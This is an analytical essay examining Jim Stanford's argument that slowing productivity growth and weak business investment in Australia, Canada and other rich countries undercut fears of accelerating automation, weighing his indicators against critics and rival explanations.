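# Jim Stanford's argument that slow productivity growth contradicts claims of accelerating automation

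## What does Stanford argue, and why should automation show up in productivity figures?

Jim Stanford is a Canadian labour economist who has argued since 2018 that machines are not replacing human work any faster than they used to. His evidence is indirect because nobody keeps a reliable count of the jobs that machines take. But statisticians have long measured labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour of work, adjusted for inflation. Stanford reasons that if machines were taking over work at a growing pace, each remaining worker would account for more output and productivity growth would speed up. Instead, it has slowed in Australia, Canada and much of the rich world. He concludes that workers there have more to fear from weak investment and bad jobs than from robots.

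Stanford came to the subject from the labour movement. The Centre for Future Work's *About the Director* page lists more than 20 years as economist and director of policy at Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, which grew out of the Canadian Auto Workers. From 2016 through 2024, Stanford was founding director of the Australian Centre for Future Work, part of the Australia Institute, a progressive think tank. Stanford now directs a separate Centre for Future Work in Vancouver and holds posts at McMaster University and the University of Sydney.

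Stanford makes this argument in several texts with overlapping titles. He presented it to an Australian Senate committee in January 2018, in *The Future of Work Is What We Make It*, and added the algebra in an April talk of the same title. An essay for Canadian readers, *The Future of Work* (2019), followed. The fullest version is *The Robots are NOT Coming* (2020), which assembles eight indicators for Australia. A Canadian counterpart, *Where are the Robots?*, reviews nine, according to the Centre for Future Work's release. Two more Canadian papers address related questions. *Thinking Twice About Technology and the Future of Work* links slow productivity growth to low business investment, and *Bargaining Tech*, which Stanford wrote with Kathy Bennett, discusses how workers can influence the technology they work with.

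Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. If machines were replacing workers faster than in earlier decades, labour productivity would be growing faster than in earlier decades.
2. Labour productivity is growing more slowly than in earlier decades.
3. So machines are not replacing workers faster than in earlier decades.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its two premises. Premise 2 is a statistical claim, while Premise 1 is an economic claim that is less certain than Stanford suggests.

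### The estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk

Stanford set out to answer a fear about automation that the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had quantified. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning specialists first read the official descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each as fully automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on nine ratings per occupation, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. The 47% is the share of American workers who, in 2010, held jobs with a probability above 0.7.

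The model closely reproduced the labels people had assigned by hand, but this doesn't show that its predictions match events. Frey and Osborne themselves note that one can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only once it has been computerised.

The two Oxford researchers described the jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many would actually be automated. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new work that the technology might create. Stanford states the estimate more strongly. In his Senate submission, he writes that economists estimate close to half of jobs could disappear "within a few years"; in *The Robots are NOT Coming*, he writes that, according to some studies, up to half of jobs face a high probability of automation within a decade. He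 is therefore partly arguing against the popular version of the estimate. He and the two Oxford researchers mostly agree on the hurdles between a laboratory demonstration and a working business (safety rules, capital costs, public acceptance).

### Employment, output and productivity

The April 2018 slides start from an identity that holds in any economy at any time:

E = Q / q

E is the number of people in work, Q is real output and q is output per worker. An economy that produces 7,000 units of output at 70 units per worker employs 100 people. Put in growth rates, employment grows at roughly the rate of output minus the rate of productivity. (One can also count labour in hours. The choice matters where part-time work is spreading, because output per worker can then fall while output per hour does not. Stanford's Australian figures count workers.)

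Stanford uses the identity to sort the usual opinions about robots into two camps, and he rejects both. Pessimists assume that output (Q) is fixed, so when robots raise productivity (q), employment (E) has to fall, and wages fall with it. Optimists assume instead that E is fixed at the number of people who want work. They expect the market to find other jobs for the workers machines displace, so higher q leads to higher output and pay.

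Stanford answers the pessimist by pointing out that output responds to demand. Railways, mass production and computers all set off waves of business investment, which created work. People also have to design, build and maintain the machines, and new products bring new occupations. Stanford also disagrees with the optimist, because he sees no reason why the number of new jobs should match the number lost, or why a deregulated labour market should reach full employment by itself. Business investment was the main source of new work for displaced people in past upheavals, and it is now weak.

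In *The Robots are NOT Coming*, Stanford argues that the debate over whether automation is good or bad for workers is premature. Utopians who look forward to a life of leisure and dystopians who expect mass unemployment both assume, without checking, that technology is speeding up. The identity shows why this assumption should be checked first. The two sides disagree about what happens to E and Q, but both expect q to rise. If q is not rising any faster than before, neither of the changes they predict has begun.

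Rapid replacement of workers should bring rapid productivity growth, but Stanford insists that rapid productivity growth need not bring unemployment. His evidence is that Australian productivity grew by about 2% a year through the long postwar expansion, when unemployment was low and few people worried about automation.

### How fast would productivity have to grow?

One of the April 2018 slides compares the productivity path implied by losing 47% of jobs with actual growth of under 2% a year. The slide doesn't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed. If an economy produced the same output with 53% of its workers, output per worker would be 1/0.53 times what it was, or 89% higher. That is growth of about 6.6% a year over ten years, or about 3.2% a year over twenty. If output also grew, productivity would have to rise even faster.

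Frey and Osborne gave no date and did not predict that the jobs would go, so slow productivity growth in the 2010s does not refute them. But the calculation does rule out the idea that losses on that scale were already under way, unless other factors hid them. Productivity also depends on education, management, infrastructure and the mix of industries, and any of these can get worse. But if automation was adding 3.2% a year and total growth was less than 2%, everything else together would have had to subtract more than 1% a year, which would be unusual and would need explaining.

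Several other economists drew the same inference at about the same time. Adam Corlett (2017) did so in *'The rise of the robots' and 'productivity pessimism' can't both be right*, written for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank. The British government's industrial strategy proclaimed an unprecedented technological revolution while official forecasters were lowering their forecasts for productivity growth. Corlett called the two outlooks "fundamentally at odds" because replacing human work must mean producing more goods and services in the same hours or fewer. But Corlett was more cautious than Stanford about the future, and warned that forecasters had failed to foresee earlier productivity surges.

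Mark Paul made this case about the United States in *Don't Fear the Robots*, a 2018 report for the Roosevelt Institute and Duke University. Paul wrote that rapid technological change "necessitates rising labor productivity" and that the American problem was too few robots. Paul also addressed the objection that official statistics miss the gains. They leave out much of what people get free online, for example, but one study Paul cites found that counting free entertainment would add less than 0.02% a year to GDP growth. The objection that the gains arrive only after long delays is harder to dismiss, and it has become the main one since generative AI appeared.

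Paul thanks Dean Baker, an American economist who had been making this argument for years, so these writers did not all arrive at it independently. In *On the Money*, Baker (2026) still doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom, and hence that it will bring large job losses. Like Stanford, he adds that a boom would not have to cause such losses, since American productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973 without mass unemployment.

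### Does it follow "by definition"?

In the Senate submission, Stanford wrote that faster replacement of workers "would be reflected in" faster productivity growth. *The Robots are NOT Coming* (2020) made the stronger claim that if machines were replacing labour in any aggregate sense, productivity growth "would have to accelerate, by definition". A small invented economy helps show when that is true.

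Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Fifty work in factories and produce 100 units each, and fifty work in shops and produce 40 each. Total output is 7,000 units, an average of 70 per worker. The factories then automate, so that 40 people can produce what 50 did before. The effect on average productivity depends on where the other ten workers go.

| The ten displaced workers | Total output | People in work | Output per worker | Change |
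|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay unemployed | 7,000 | 90 | 77.8 | +11.1% |
| take shop jobs, producing 40 each | 7,400 | 100 | 74 | +5.7% |
| hand out flyers, producing 10 each | 7,100 | 100 | 71 | +1.4% |

Every row has the same machines and the same number of people who lost a factory job. Yet productivity rises eight times as much when those people stay idle as when they end up handing out flyers. If the change takes ten years, the flyer case adds about 0.14% a year to productivity growth, which is too little to notice among the ordinary ups and downs of the national accounts.

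Slow productivity growth is strong evidence against mass technological unemployment. As Stanford says, the top row is nearly true by definition, because producing the same output with fewer employed people means higher output per employed person. The result holds even in a slump. If the jobless spend less and firms cut output and staff in proportion, output per employed person stays at 77.8. But slow growth is only weak evidence against displacement into poor jobs, and a worker who has gone from a factory to work on a street corner has good reason to say that a machine took the factory job.

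This is a particular problem for Stanford, who emphasises the supply of poor jobs. The first of the "contrarian insights" in the 2019 essay is that work cannot disappear, partly because the labour market keeps creating low-productivity jobs, such as handing out flyers, that still earn somebody a profit. The second is that technology is not accelerating, since productivity growth is slowing. The more of these jobs the labour market creates, the weaker slow productivity growth is as evidence that technology is not accelerating.

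Premise 1 has a further gap, because some machines displace people without saving much money. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call these "so-so technologies". Their leading example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents and is worse in most people's opinion. In their model, the productivity gain from automating a task is proportional to the cost it saves. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and software that does the same work costs $28.50, the saving is 5% of the cost of that task, although the clerk loses the full $30. Low wages make the gain smaller still, so they may well go together with disappointing automation.

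If a so-so machine replaces a clerk who then stays out of work, output per employed person still rises, so such machines do not reconcile the forecast of mass joblessness with slow productivity growth. They can help explain slow growth if the clerk finds another job, because the economy then gains only the small saving on the old task and whatever the clerk produces in the new job, which may not be much.

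Acemoglu and Restrepo also have figures that can be used to test the "by definition" claim directly. They infer displacement from the share of each American industry's income that goes to workers, and attribute to automation any part of a fall that changes in wages and capital costs cannot explain. On this measure, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, and by 0.7% a year between 1987 and 2017. Between the same periods, productivity growth, which they measure by GDP per head, fell from 2.4% to 1.54% a year. Stanford's first premise rules out this combination of faster displacement and slower productivity growth.

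The displacement figure is a residual, and Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that changes in firms' market power could distort it. But the shift against labour was larger in industries with more robots and more routine work, as one would expect if machines were the cause. They offer several reasons for the slow productivity growth, including "so-so technologies" and a decline in the creation of new tasks for workers. The acceleration they find is modest, about a fifth of a percentage point a year, whereas losing 47% of jobs over twenty years would mean losing about 3% of them every year. An economist who accepts their estimates could still agree with Stanford about the popular forecasts, but not about the definition.

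Stanford has a partial reply, since *The Robots are NOT Coming* also uses the capital-labour ratio, which is the real value of buildings, machinery and other capital per employed person. This ratio depends much less on where displaced workers end up. In the invented economy, the factories have bought new machines and 100 people are still employed, so capital per worker rises even if ten of them are handing out flyers. Cheap software is the exception, because it can take over a lot of work while adding very little to the capital stock.

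## What do the figures for Australia, Canada and other rich countries show?

Business investment and productivity growth have both slowed, especially in Australia and Canada, which supports Stanford's second premise. Stanford's *The Robots are NOT Coming* presents eight Australian indicators, all from before the pandemic. The fall in machinery per worker and the long slowdown in productivity growth hold up well to criticism. The other six are weaker evidence of how fast machines are replacing people.

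Stanford updated most of these series in *Productivity in the Real World* (2025). In May 2026, David Peetz repeated many of the newer figures in *Submission to Senate Select Committee on Productivity in Australia*, on behalf of the Australian Centre for Future Work. The submission is therefore not an independent check on the investment data, but it adds a better measure of productivity.

| Indicator for Australia | Stanford's 2020 figures | Update |
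|---|---|---|
| Business spending on research and software | 2% of GDP in 2008, 1.75% in 2019 | Research alone is down by about a third since the mid-2000s |
| Business investment in machinery and equipment | 7.5% of GDP in 1960–1990, 3.75% since 2017 | About 4% over the past decade |
| All business investment | 17.5% of GDP in 2012, under 11% by the end of 2019 | 11% on average since 2017 |
| National research spending | 1.79% of GDP in 2017, against an OECD average of 2.37% | Businesses spent less than half the OECD average in 2021 |
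| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 83 in 2017, against a world average of 99 in 2018 | – |
| Capital per worker | Down 1.4% in 2016–2019; machinery alone down 6% since 2014 | Down 5% in 2021–2024 |
| Growth in output per worker | About 2% a year after the war, under 1% in the 2000s, about −0.4% since 2017 | No growth since 2020 |
| New jobs, 2014–2019 | 236,000 in private industries that do more research, 526,000 in those that do less, 594,000 in mostly public ones | Mostly public industries supplied 53% of new jobs after 2019 |

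The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. The eight indicators overlap a good deal because total business investment includes machinery, research and software, and the capital stock is what remains of past investment after wear and tear.

### Investment

Australian firms' spending on machinery is about half the share of GDP that it was in the postwar decades. The share held at around 7% until the 2008 financial crisis and then dropped. The 2020 report puts the postwar share at 7.5% and the 2025 report puts it at 8% or more, but this difference is small compared with the fall.

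Measuring the drop in total business investment from 2012 exaggerates it, because a mining boom was then at its height. Companies were building very expensive plants to export natural gas, and spending fell as they finished them. The postwar average of 18% of GDP is a fairer starting point, but today's 11% is still well below that. And machinery spending began to fall before the boom ended.

A more serious problem is that these figures are shares of spending, and some equipment has become much cheaper. If the price of computers halves and a firm cuts its computer budget by 30%, it still buys 40% more computers. In Stanford's own data, spending on machinery was a slightly smaller share of GDP in the mid-2000s than in the postwar decades, yet the real stock of machinery per worker grew fivefold between 1960 and 2010. Economic growth explains part of that increase, and cheaper equipment probably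 explains much of the rest.

Investment figures can also miss rented computing. Statisticians count a server as investment when a firm buys it, but if the firm rents the same capacity from a cloud company, they treat the fee as a running cost, like electricity. The cloud company's servers count as investment in the country where they are located, so an Australian insurer that runs its software on rented machines in Singapore adds nothing to Australian investment by doing so. Productivity figures are less affected, because if the software lets the insurer do the same business with fewer staff, its output per worker should rise no matter who owns the servers.

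The investment figures do include software that firms buy or write themselves. Spending on software and research together fell by an eighth as a share of GDP between 2008 and 2019, while research alone has fallen by about a third since the mid-2000s. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap suggests that software spending stayed level or grew. This weakens the indicator as evidence about office work, which software is more likely than machinery to take over.

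### Machinery per worker

The machinery stock per worker avoids the price problem because statisticians adjust it for inflation and for wear and tear. Its fivefold increase over fifty years averages about 3.3% a year. It then peaked in 2014 and fell by 6% over the next five years, which is hard to reconcile with physical equipment replacing workers at an accelerating rate.

The ratio for all capital, which includes buildings, mines and gas plants, is harder to interpret. In the 2020 report, Stanford describes a decline that began in 2016. The 2025 report describes one that began in 2021 and had reduced capital per worker by about A$30,000 by 2024. The pandemic came between the two, and Stanford also changed his source for employment, so they should not be treated as a single long decline.

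Population growth also contributed to the later fall in capital per worker. Immigration surged after the lockdowns, and at its fastest in 2023 the working-age population was growing by more than 3% a year. When the workforce grows that quickly, capital per worker can fall even if firms keep all their equipment. Employers were still adding people faster than equipment, the opposite of what would be expected if machines were replacing workers on a large scale. But the average could hide replacement in some industries, such as banks closing branches, while others, such as cafés, were hiring.

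### Productivity

In the 1990s, growth in output per worker returned to its postwar pace of about 2% a year. It slowed to less than 1% a year in the 2000s and slowed further in the 2010s. From 2017, output per worker fell by almost 0.4% a year. Stanford calls this shocking, but three years of productivity data deserve little weight. Firms tend to keep staff when business is slack, which temporarily lowers output per worker, and statisticians often revise the figures.

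Productivity figures for short periods can be misleading. During the pandemic, measured productivity jumped and then fell back for reasons that had little to do with automation. It rose when lockdowns closed restaurants and shops, where output per worker is low, and fell when those businesses reopened.

Part-time work may also exaggerate the slowdown in the 2020 figures, which measure output per worker instead of per hour. Almost one in three Australian jobs was part-time by 2017, according to Stanford's Senate submission. The 2025 report, which mostly uses output per hour, puts productivity growth at 1.25% a year from 2000 to 2020, higher than the earlier figures but still well below 2%. The switch to hours probably explains much of the difference, though revisions may have contributed.

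Productivity is also hard to measure in public services, because their output has no market price. Peetz explains that statisticians measure the output of defence and policy-making by the labour that goes into them, so measured productivity there cannot grow. In hospitals they count treatments and consultations, so a nurse who spends longer with each patient lowers measured productivity. As public services employ a larger share of workers, they pull down the national average even if nothing has gone wrong. Stanford makes this point too, and notes that productivity in the market sector grew about twice as fast as in the whole economy between the end of 2019 and early 2025. But growth in the whole economy was close to zero, so market-sector growth was also slow.

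Part-time work, public services and the business cycle cannot explain the long slowdown, because it also appears in Peetz's preferred measure. That measure counts hours, covers only the market sector, and averages growth over whole economic cycles, from one peak to the next. It shows productivity growing fastest in the decades before 1984–85 and in the cycle from 1993–94 to 1998–99. Growth then slowed substantially in the years to 2021–22, when the series ends. Peetz also cites the economist John Quiggin, who attributed the 1990s surge mostly to overestimation and to people working harder for a time.

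Mining still distorts the market-sector figures. Its labour productivity has fallen on average since 2000, because companies use up the easiest deposits first and high ore prices make it worthwhile to dig for poorer ones. Mining is also one of the few Australian industries that use driverless trucks and trains. Depletion lowered output per worker while the machines raised it, so falling productivity does not prove that automation is absent. Stanford thinks these vehicles have had little effect on total employment, and he is probably right.

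### Research, robots and new jobs

Research spending is weak evidence of whether technology is displacing workers, because it measures invention more than use. An Australian factory can install German machines without doing any research of its own. Australia ranked 18th of 36 OECD countries for research spending in 2017, and its spending had fallen by 0.39% of GDP since 2010, the third-largest drop. These figures are reasons to worry about Australian innovation, but Australian employers could still be replacing people with technology from elsewhere.

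The robot figures mostly reflect which industries a country has. Car plants use a lot of robots, and mass car production in Australia has ended. Australia's robot density could therefore be low because robot-using factories closed, even if the remaining ones were automating quickly. The figure also covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether automation is speeding up. Industrial robots are also a small part of automation in Australia, which had only about 7,000 of them.

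Robot adoption did accelerate worldwide, with annual installations more than doubling between 2013 and 2018, to 422,000. Stanford reports this and answers that Germany, Japan and South Korea, which use far more robots than Australia, have had lower unemployment and stronger wage growth. This is a good reply to the claim that robots cause mass unemployment, but it does not rule out that robots are displacing workers faster than before.

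The last indicator compares job creation across industries, grouped by the share of output that firms spend on research. Between 2014 and 2019, the private industries that did less research added more than twice as many jobs as those that did more. Stanford takes this as a sign that Australia is moving towards low-technology work. But one would expect the same pattern if machines were pushing people out of advanced industries and into café and delivery work. Manufacturing, which does the most research relative to its size, lost 27,000 jobs over the period, and the figures don't separate jobs lost to machines from jobs lost to factory closures. The grouping is also rough, since mining counts as a low-research industry even though it uses driverless trucks.

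### Canada and the rest of the rich world

The Canadian figures are similar. In *Thinking Twice About Technology* (2020), written for the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, Stanford calculates that labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 1960 to 2000 and by 0.6% a year from 2000 to 2018. Machinery investment fell by more than a third as a share of GDP after 2000. Starting from 2000, the peak of the dot-com boom, makes the fall look larger, but the capital stock also points to weak investment, since after depreciation it was growing more slowly than employment.

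According to Xu's *Canadian businesses slow in robotic technology adoption, report says* (2022), Stanford's 2022 report *Where are the Robots?* found that the typical Canadian worker was using 11% less machinery and equipment than in 2014. This fall was larger than the 6% Stanford had found for Australia, but over a longer period. The pattern of new jobs was also similar to Australia's. Most were in health care, education and private services such as retail and hospitality, and few were in technology-intensive industries, according to the Centre for Future Work's *Canadian Workers Need More Technology, Not Less* (2022).

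Researchers with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions about Canadian investment. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Decapitalization* (2022), from a business-friendly think tank, found that business capital per member of the labour force was declining and that investment had been weak since 2015, in machinery and intellectual property as well as buildings. ITIF's *Underinvestment in Capital Equipment Hinders Canadian Productivity Growth* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank, found that investment in industrial machinery fell by 26% relative to GDP between 2012–13 and 2022–23. Mineral exploration fell by 59%, so Canada had its own resource slump, which probably explains some of the fall in machinery investment.

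Government of Canada figures show that only 2.0% of enterprises in the surveyed industries had adopted robotics by 2022, while 94.7% said the technology was not relevant to their business. These percentages count every firm equally, although a single large car plant may employ more people than hundreds of small firms. National averages can also miss a lot of change inside companies. Statistics Canada's *Research to Insights* describes an "innovation paradox", in which many businesses report new products and processes but the economic returns are modest.

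Stanford's 2018 submission compares average productivity growth in Australia and the OECD as a whole from the 1960s to 2016. Growth was rapid until the late 1970s, slower in the 1980s and 1990s, and slower again after the 2008 crisis, although that last slowdown was small in Australia. Australia did worse in the following years. The 2025 report puts its growth at 0.39% a year from 2013 to 2023, 29th among 37 OECD countries. Ireland came first with almost 5% a year, largely because multinational companies book profits there to save tax.

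The United States has done better than most rich countries. Stanford reports that productivity in American business almost doubled after 1990, or grew by roughly 2% a year. He attributes part of this to a few technology industries. Output per hour in semiconductor manufacturing, for example, rose by about 32,000%, a figure that adjusts for how powerful chips have become. The American record weakens any claim that productivity has stagnated across the rich world. But 2% a year is still less than the roughly 3% that Baker cites for 1947 to 1973, so it doesn't show that machines were replacing workers faster than in the postwar decades.

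### Few layoffs and few job moves

Job turnover is not among Stanford's eight indicators, although people sometimes cite it in the same debate. The Centre for Future Work used it for another purpose in 2019, when it interpreted the rarity of voluntary departures as a sign that workers felt insecure. Turnover includes both people who choose to leave and people who lose their jobs, and the two have to be distinguished.

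Australians now change jobs very rarely. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Job mobility* (2026) puts the job mobility rate at 7.2% for the year to February 2026, down from 7.7% a year earlier. Stephen Johnson, in *Record-low number of Australians changing jobs as labour market slows*, reports that this is the lowest rate since records began in 1972. In 1989, almost one worker in five changed jobs, according to The Nightly's *Is the Great Resignation over?*

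Job mobility can be low because workers are frightened, like their jobs, or see few better ones. John Buchanan, a labour market researcher at the University of Sydney, told Johnson that workers were "uncertain and scared", and mentioned household debt, interest rates and war in the Middle East as well as AI. Those worries may explain the latest fall, but the rate has been declining since the 1970s. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Job mobility continues to decline into 2026* (2026), mobility has usually peaked around times of economic uncertainty, such as the approach to the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s. So fear does not always keep people in their jobs, perhaps because layoffs force some to move.

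The retrenchment rate, the share of workers who lose their jobs through layoffs or business failure, bears more directly on automation. It was 1.8% in the year to February 2026, compared with a record low of 1.3% in 2023 and a high of 7.2% during the 1991 recession. If employers were dismissing large numbers of people because machines could do their work, the rate should be rising, but it fell slightly from the year before.

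But an employer can automate without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people go. About 2.1 million Australians left or lost a job during the year, and only 258,000 of them were laid off or saw their business fail. Each of the other departures gave an employer a chance to replace a person with a machine without raising the layoff rate. If many employers had done so, hiring should have dropped, but it barely changed. The Australian Bureau of Statistics counted 2.4 million people who had started their current job within the year, only 13,000 fewer than the year before.

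## If robots are not the problem, what does Stanford think is?

Stanford thinks the problem is stagnation. Businesses invest too little, so workers have less equipment and productivity stalls. New jobs then appear mostly in services that pay badly and use little machinery. In *The Robots are NOT Coming*, he sees little risk that robots will put many Australians out of work, but a clear risk that more will end up in insecure jobs in shops, cafés and hotels. Most Australian forecasters and officials agree that weak investment is part of the problem, but they explain it differently.

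### How cheap labour discourages machinery

A firm has reason to buy a labour-saving machine if it costs less than the work it saves. Suppose a restaurant can lease a machine for $25,000 a year that saves 1,000 hours of work. The restaurant gains $5,000 a year if staff cost $30 an hour, but loses $5,000 if they cost $20, so at the lower wage it is better off continuing to hire people. Low pay also makes it profitable to create jobs that would not otherwise exist, such as the flyer distributors in Stanford's 2019 essay.

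Delivery and ride-hailing platforms are the extreme case. They don't pay drivers for the time between orders, so idle drivers cost them nothing and make the service faster. In the 2025 report, Stanford calls this "an enormous drag on productivity". The example illustrates the incentive well, but the drag on the whole economy must be small, since he counts these workers in the tens of thousands. If 100,000 people spent half their working time waiting, the loss would equal the work of 50,000 people, or less than 0.4% of a workforce of about 14 million.

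This feedback makes it hard to say what started the decline. In the 2019 essay, Stanford attributes falling capital per worker to the growth of low-grade jobs. In the 2020 report, he mostly argues that weak investment leads to low-grade jobs. Both can be true, so he proposes remedies to raise both wages and investment.

### Why do firms invest so little?

Stanford's main complaint is that companies pay out their profits instead of reinvesting them. Gross corporate profits rose from 17.6% of Australian GDP in 1980 to 25.7% in 2024, while business investment fell, so Australian companies as a whole were not short of money. He says Canadian companies' profits went to dividends, share buybacks, financial hoards and executive pay, but gives no amounts. High payouts don't prove that shareholders' demands displaced investment, because a company with few worthwhile projects will also return money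 to its owners.

Stanford has less evidence about property speculation. The 2020 report criticises tax preferences for property development and mining but doesn't estimate how much money they divert from machinery. Some of his opponents share the concern, though. *Surging United States Leaves Canadian Workers Behind*, by Robson and Bafale for the C.D. Howe Institute, lists a long-standing tilt towards housing among the reasons for Canada's weak business investment.

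Stanford also attributes weak investment to weak demand. A café with empty tables has no reason to buy a second coffee machine, and he argues that policies that hold down wages also hold down spending. He notes that unemployed people and those who wanted more hours together made up over 10% of the labour force for almost all of the past generation. However, investment is itself part of demand, so a fall in investment for any other reason would also have left the economy sluggish.

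The end of the resources boom played a part, as lower commodity prices discouraged Australian companies from starting new projects. Investment also fell in Canada after oil prices dropped, and by 2022 investment per worker was nearly 20% below its 2014 level (Statistics Canada, 2024). But mining cannot explain most of Australia's longer decline in investment. Danielle Wood, who chairs the Australian government's Productivity Commission, reports in *Growth mindset* (2025) that private investment as a share of GDP has averaged 3.5 percentage points lower since the 2008 financial crisis, and that non-mining investment alone is down 3.2 points.

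Koukoulas reports in *The business investment boom will spark a surge in productivity* that investment grew by 10.5% after inflation in the year to March 2026, the strongest result in nearly five years. Investment started from 11% of GDP, so this growth added only about one percentage point and left it far below its postwar share. A few more years of such growth would make Stanford's diagnosis outdated.

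### The postwar comparison

Stanford points to the decades after the Second World War as evidence that fast technological change can be good for workers. Unemployment averaged 1.9% from 1949 to 1974 because governments put full employment ahead of other economic goals. He argues that scarce labour gave employers a reason to mechanise. Unions helped workers claim the gains, as did Awards, which set legal minimum pay and conditions by industry. Workers took some of the gains as shorter hours. Labour's share of GDP rose from 45% in 1950 to 52.4% in 1980.

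The 2025 report compares three periods:

| Australia | 1950–1980 | 1980–2000 | 2000–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Union members, share of employment | 46% | 39% | 19% |
| Minimum wage, share of median wage | 80% | 57% | 55% |
| Days lost to disputes per 1,000 workers | 332 | 217 | 20 |

These figures show that productivity can grow rapidly where unions are strong, but they are poor evidence that unions cause the growth, because postwar Australia was also industrialising and building much of its infrastructure. Stanford accepts this and calls industrial laws "at most a secondary factor".

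The table also averages the 1980s and 1990s together. Treasury's *Economic Reform Roundtable Productivity* (2025) puts productivity growth at 1.2% a year in the 1980s and 2.3% in the 1990s. The 1990s began with a harsh recession, and employers gained more freedom to bargain firm by firm, yet productivity grew about as fast as it had in the postwar boom. Stanford attributes much of this growth to the recovery from the recession. He may be right, but the decade doesn't fit his theory that scarce labour drives productivity.

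The years after the lockdowns offered a small test of that theory, since employers suddenly found it hard to hire. In *Is productivity really a magical fix?*, Stanford (2022) noted that labour productivity was 6% higher than before the pandemic and suggested that tight labour markets might be one reason. By 2023 the gain had disappeared. Firms may need longer than that to choose and install new equipment, so the episode neither supports nor refutes his theory.

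### Technology and power at work

Stanford thinks technology can still harm workers. In the 2019 essay he argues that many innovations hardly alter production and mainly change how employers organise, supervise and pay people. His leading example is ride-hailing. Drivers still take passengers where they want to go, and the app merely replaces a phone call. The important change is that the company treats the driver as a contractor, who bears the cost of the car, accidents and quiet periods, and has no right to a minimum wage or paid holidays. Stanford probably understates the change in production, because an app that finds the nearest driver can also reduce empty driving, but a company could use the same app with drivers it employed.

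Electronic monitoring is his other example. Cameras, location tracking and software that scores performance have made supervision cheap, and a platform can dismiss a driver automatically when customer ratings fall too low. He suspects that employers who can discipline people this way have less need to motivate them with good pay and security, and that this has contributed to stagnant wages, but he doesn't estimate the effect.

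If Stanford is right, productivity figures are a poor guide to how technology affects workers. An app that shifts risk from a company to its drivers can leave the drivers worse off without changing productivity, if the number of trips and hours stays the same. So his case against mass displacement gives workers little reassurance about their pay or conditions. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer make a similar argument about the United States, blaming slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers' bargaining position.

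### Do countries with more robots treat workers better?

Stanford denies that robots caused mass unemployment in South Korea, Germany and Japan. In the 2020 report, he also suggests that advanced technology helped workers there, partly by making exports more competitive. He writes that the leading users of robots "uniformly" did better than Australia, but this comparison doesn't show that the robots helped.

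The pattern also has exceptions. Italy is among the heavier users of robots in Stanford's data, but its unemployment rate was around 10% at the time, roughly double Australia's. Japan had low unemployment, but its average wages had barely grown since the 1990s.

The successes also have other possible explanations. All three countries export cars and electronics, the industries that use most robots and have often paid well. Germany and Japan have ageing workforces, so employers there may have bought robots because workers were scarce. In that case scarcity would explain both the robots and the low unemployment. This fits Stanford's account of why firms mechanise, but it means subsidising robots in a country with ample spare labour might not bring the same results. He does say that the good outcomes also depend on wage, training and employment policies.

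### What Stanford proposes

His proposals have changed little between 2019 and 2025:

- Governments should tie tax relief to new investment, through investment credits or faster write-offs for equipment, instead of cutting company tax across the board. The 2025 report adds higher taxes on dividends, share buybacks and excessive executive pay.
- Public bodies should invest alongside private firms. Stanford's model is the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned lender that has drawn private money into renewable energy.
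- The Reserve Bank should give full employment the same weight as inflation, and the minimum wage should rise faster than prices every year. Platforms should have to pay workers for waiting time.
- Workers should receive notice of new technology and be able to negotiate over how their employer uses it, including retraining and limits on surveillance.

The last proposal draws on Canadian practice. For *Bargaining Tech*, Stanford and Bennett collected 350 provisions on technology from union agreements. According to the Centre for Future Work, they found no evidence that unions were trying to block new technology, but found that unions had largely stopped bargaining for shorter hours. Stanford and Bennett want governments to support innovation at firms that agree to negotiate with their workers about it.

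Shorter hours matter to Stanford because he doubts that workers will benefit from productivity growth automatically. Between March 2000 and March 2025, Australian output per hour grew by 27%. Hourly pay grew by 16% when adjusted for the prices of everything the country produces, while a different wage index, adjusted for consumer prices, grew by only 7%. The 16% figure is the fairer comparison because it uses the same prices as the productivity figure. The other index also tracks a fixed set of jobs, so it misses the gains from moving to better ones. Stanford calculates that, even using the 16% figure, the average worker would earn about $9,500 more a year if pay had kept up with productivity.

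A Productivity Commission researcher estimated that Australians took 23% of the productivity gains since 1980 as shorter hours, and treated this as a choice. Stanford replies that average hours fell mainly because part-time work almost doubled, to 31% of jobs, often because people lacked childcare or couldn't find full-time work. Full-time hours fell by just 3%. He wants workers to receive their share through higher wages, shorter hours and better public services.

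He also compares 24 rich countries and finds that an extra dollar of output per hour goes with only about 19 cents more in the median hourly wage. This probably understates the link, because the sample includes Ireland and Luxembourg, where companies book profits earned in other countries for tax reasons. Those profits inflate output but could hardly have gone to local workers.

### Rival explanations

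Wood puts more of the blame on government. In her account, the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s raised productivity for a time, but governments then lost interest in growth and let regulation pile up. Homes now take 50% longer to build than they did 30 years ago, mostly because of slower approvals, and New South Wales takes more than nine years on average to approve a wind project. She also notes that Australia's headline company tax rate is the fifth highest in the OECD. Business lobbies also ask for lower taxes and less regulation, and often for weaker unions, but the Productivity Commission's own 2015 review found little robust evidence that changes in workplace law had affected national productivity.

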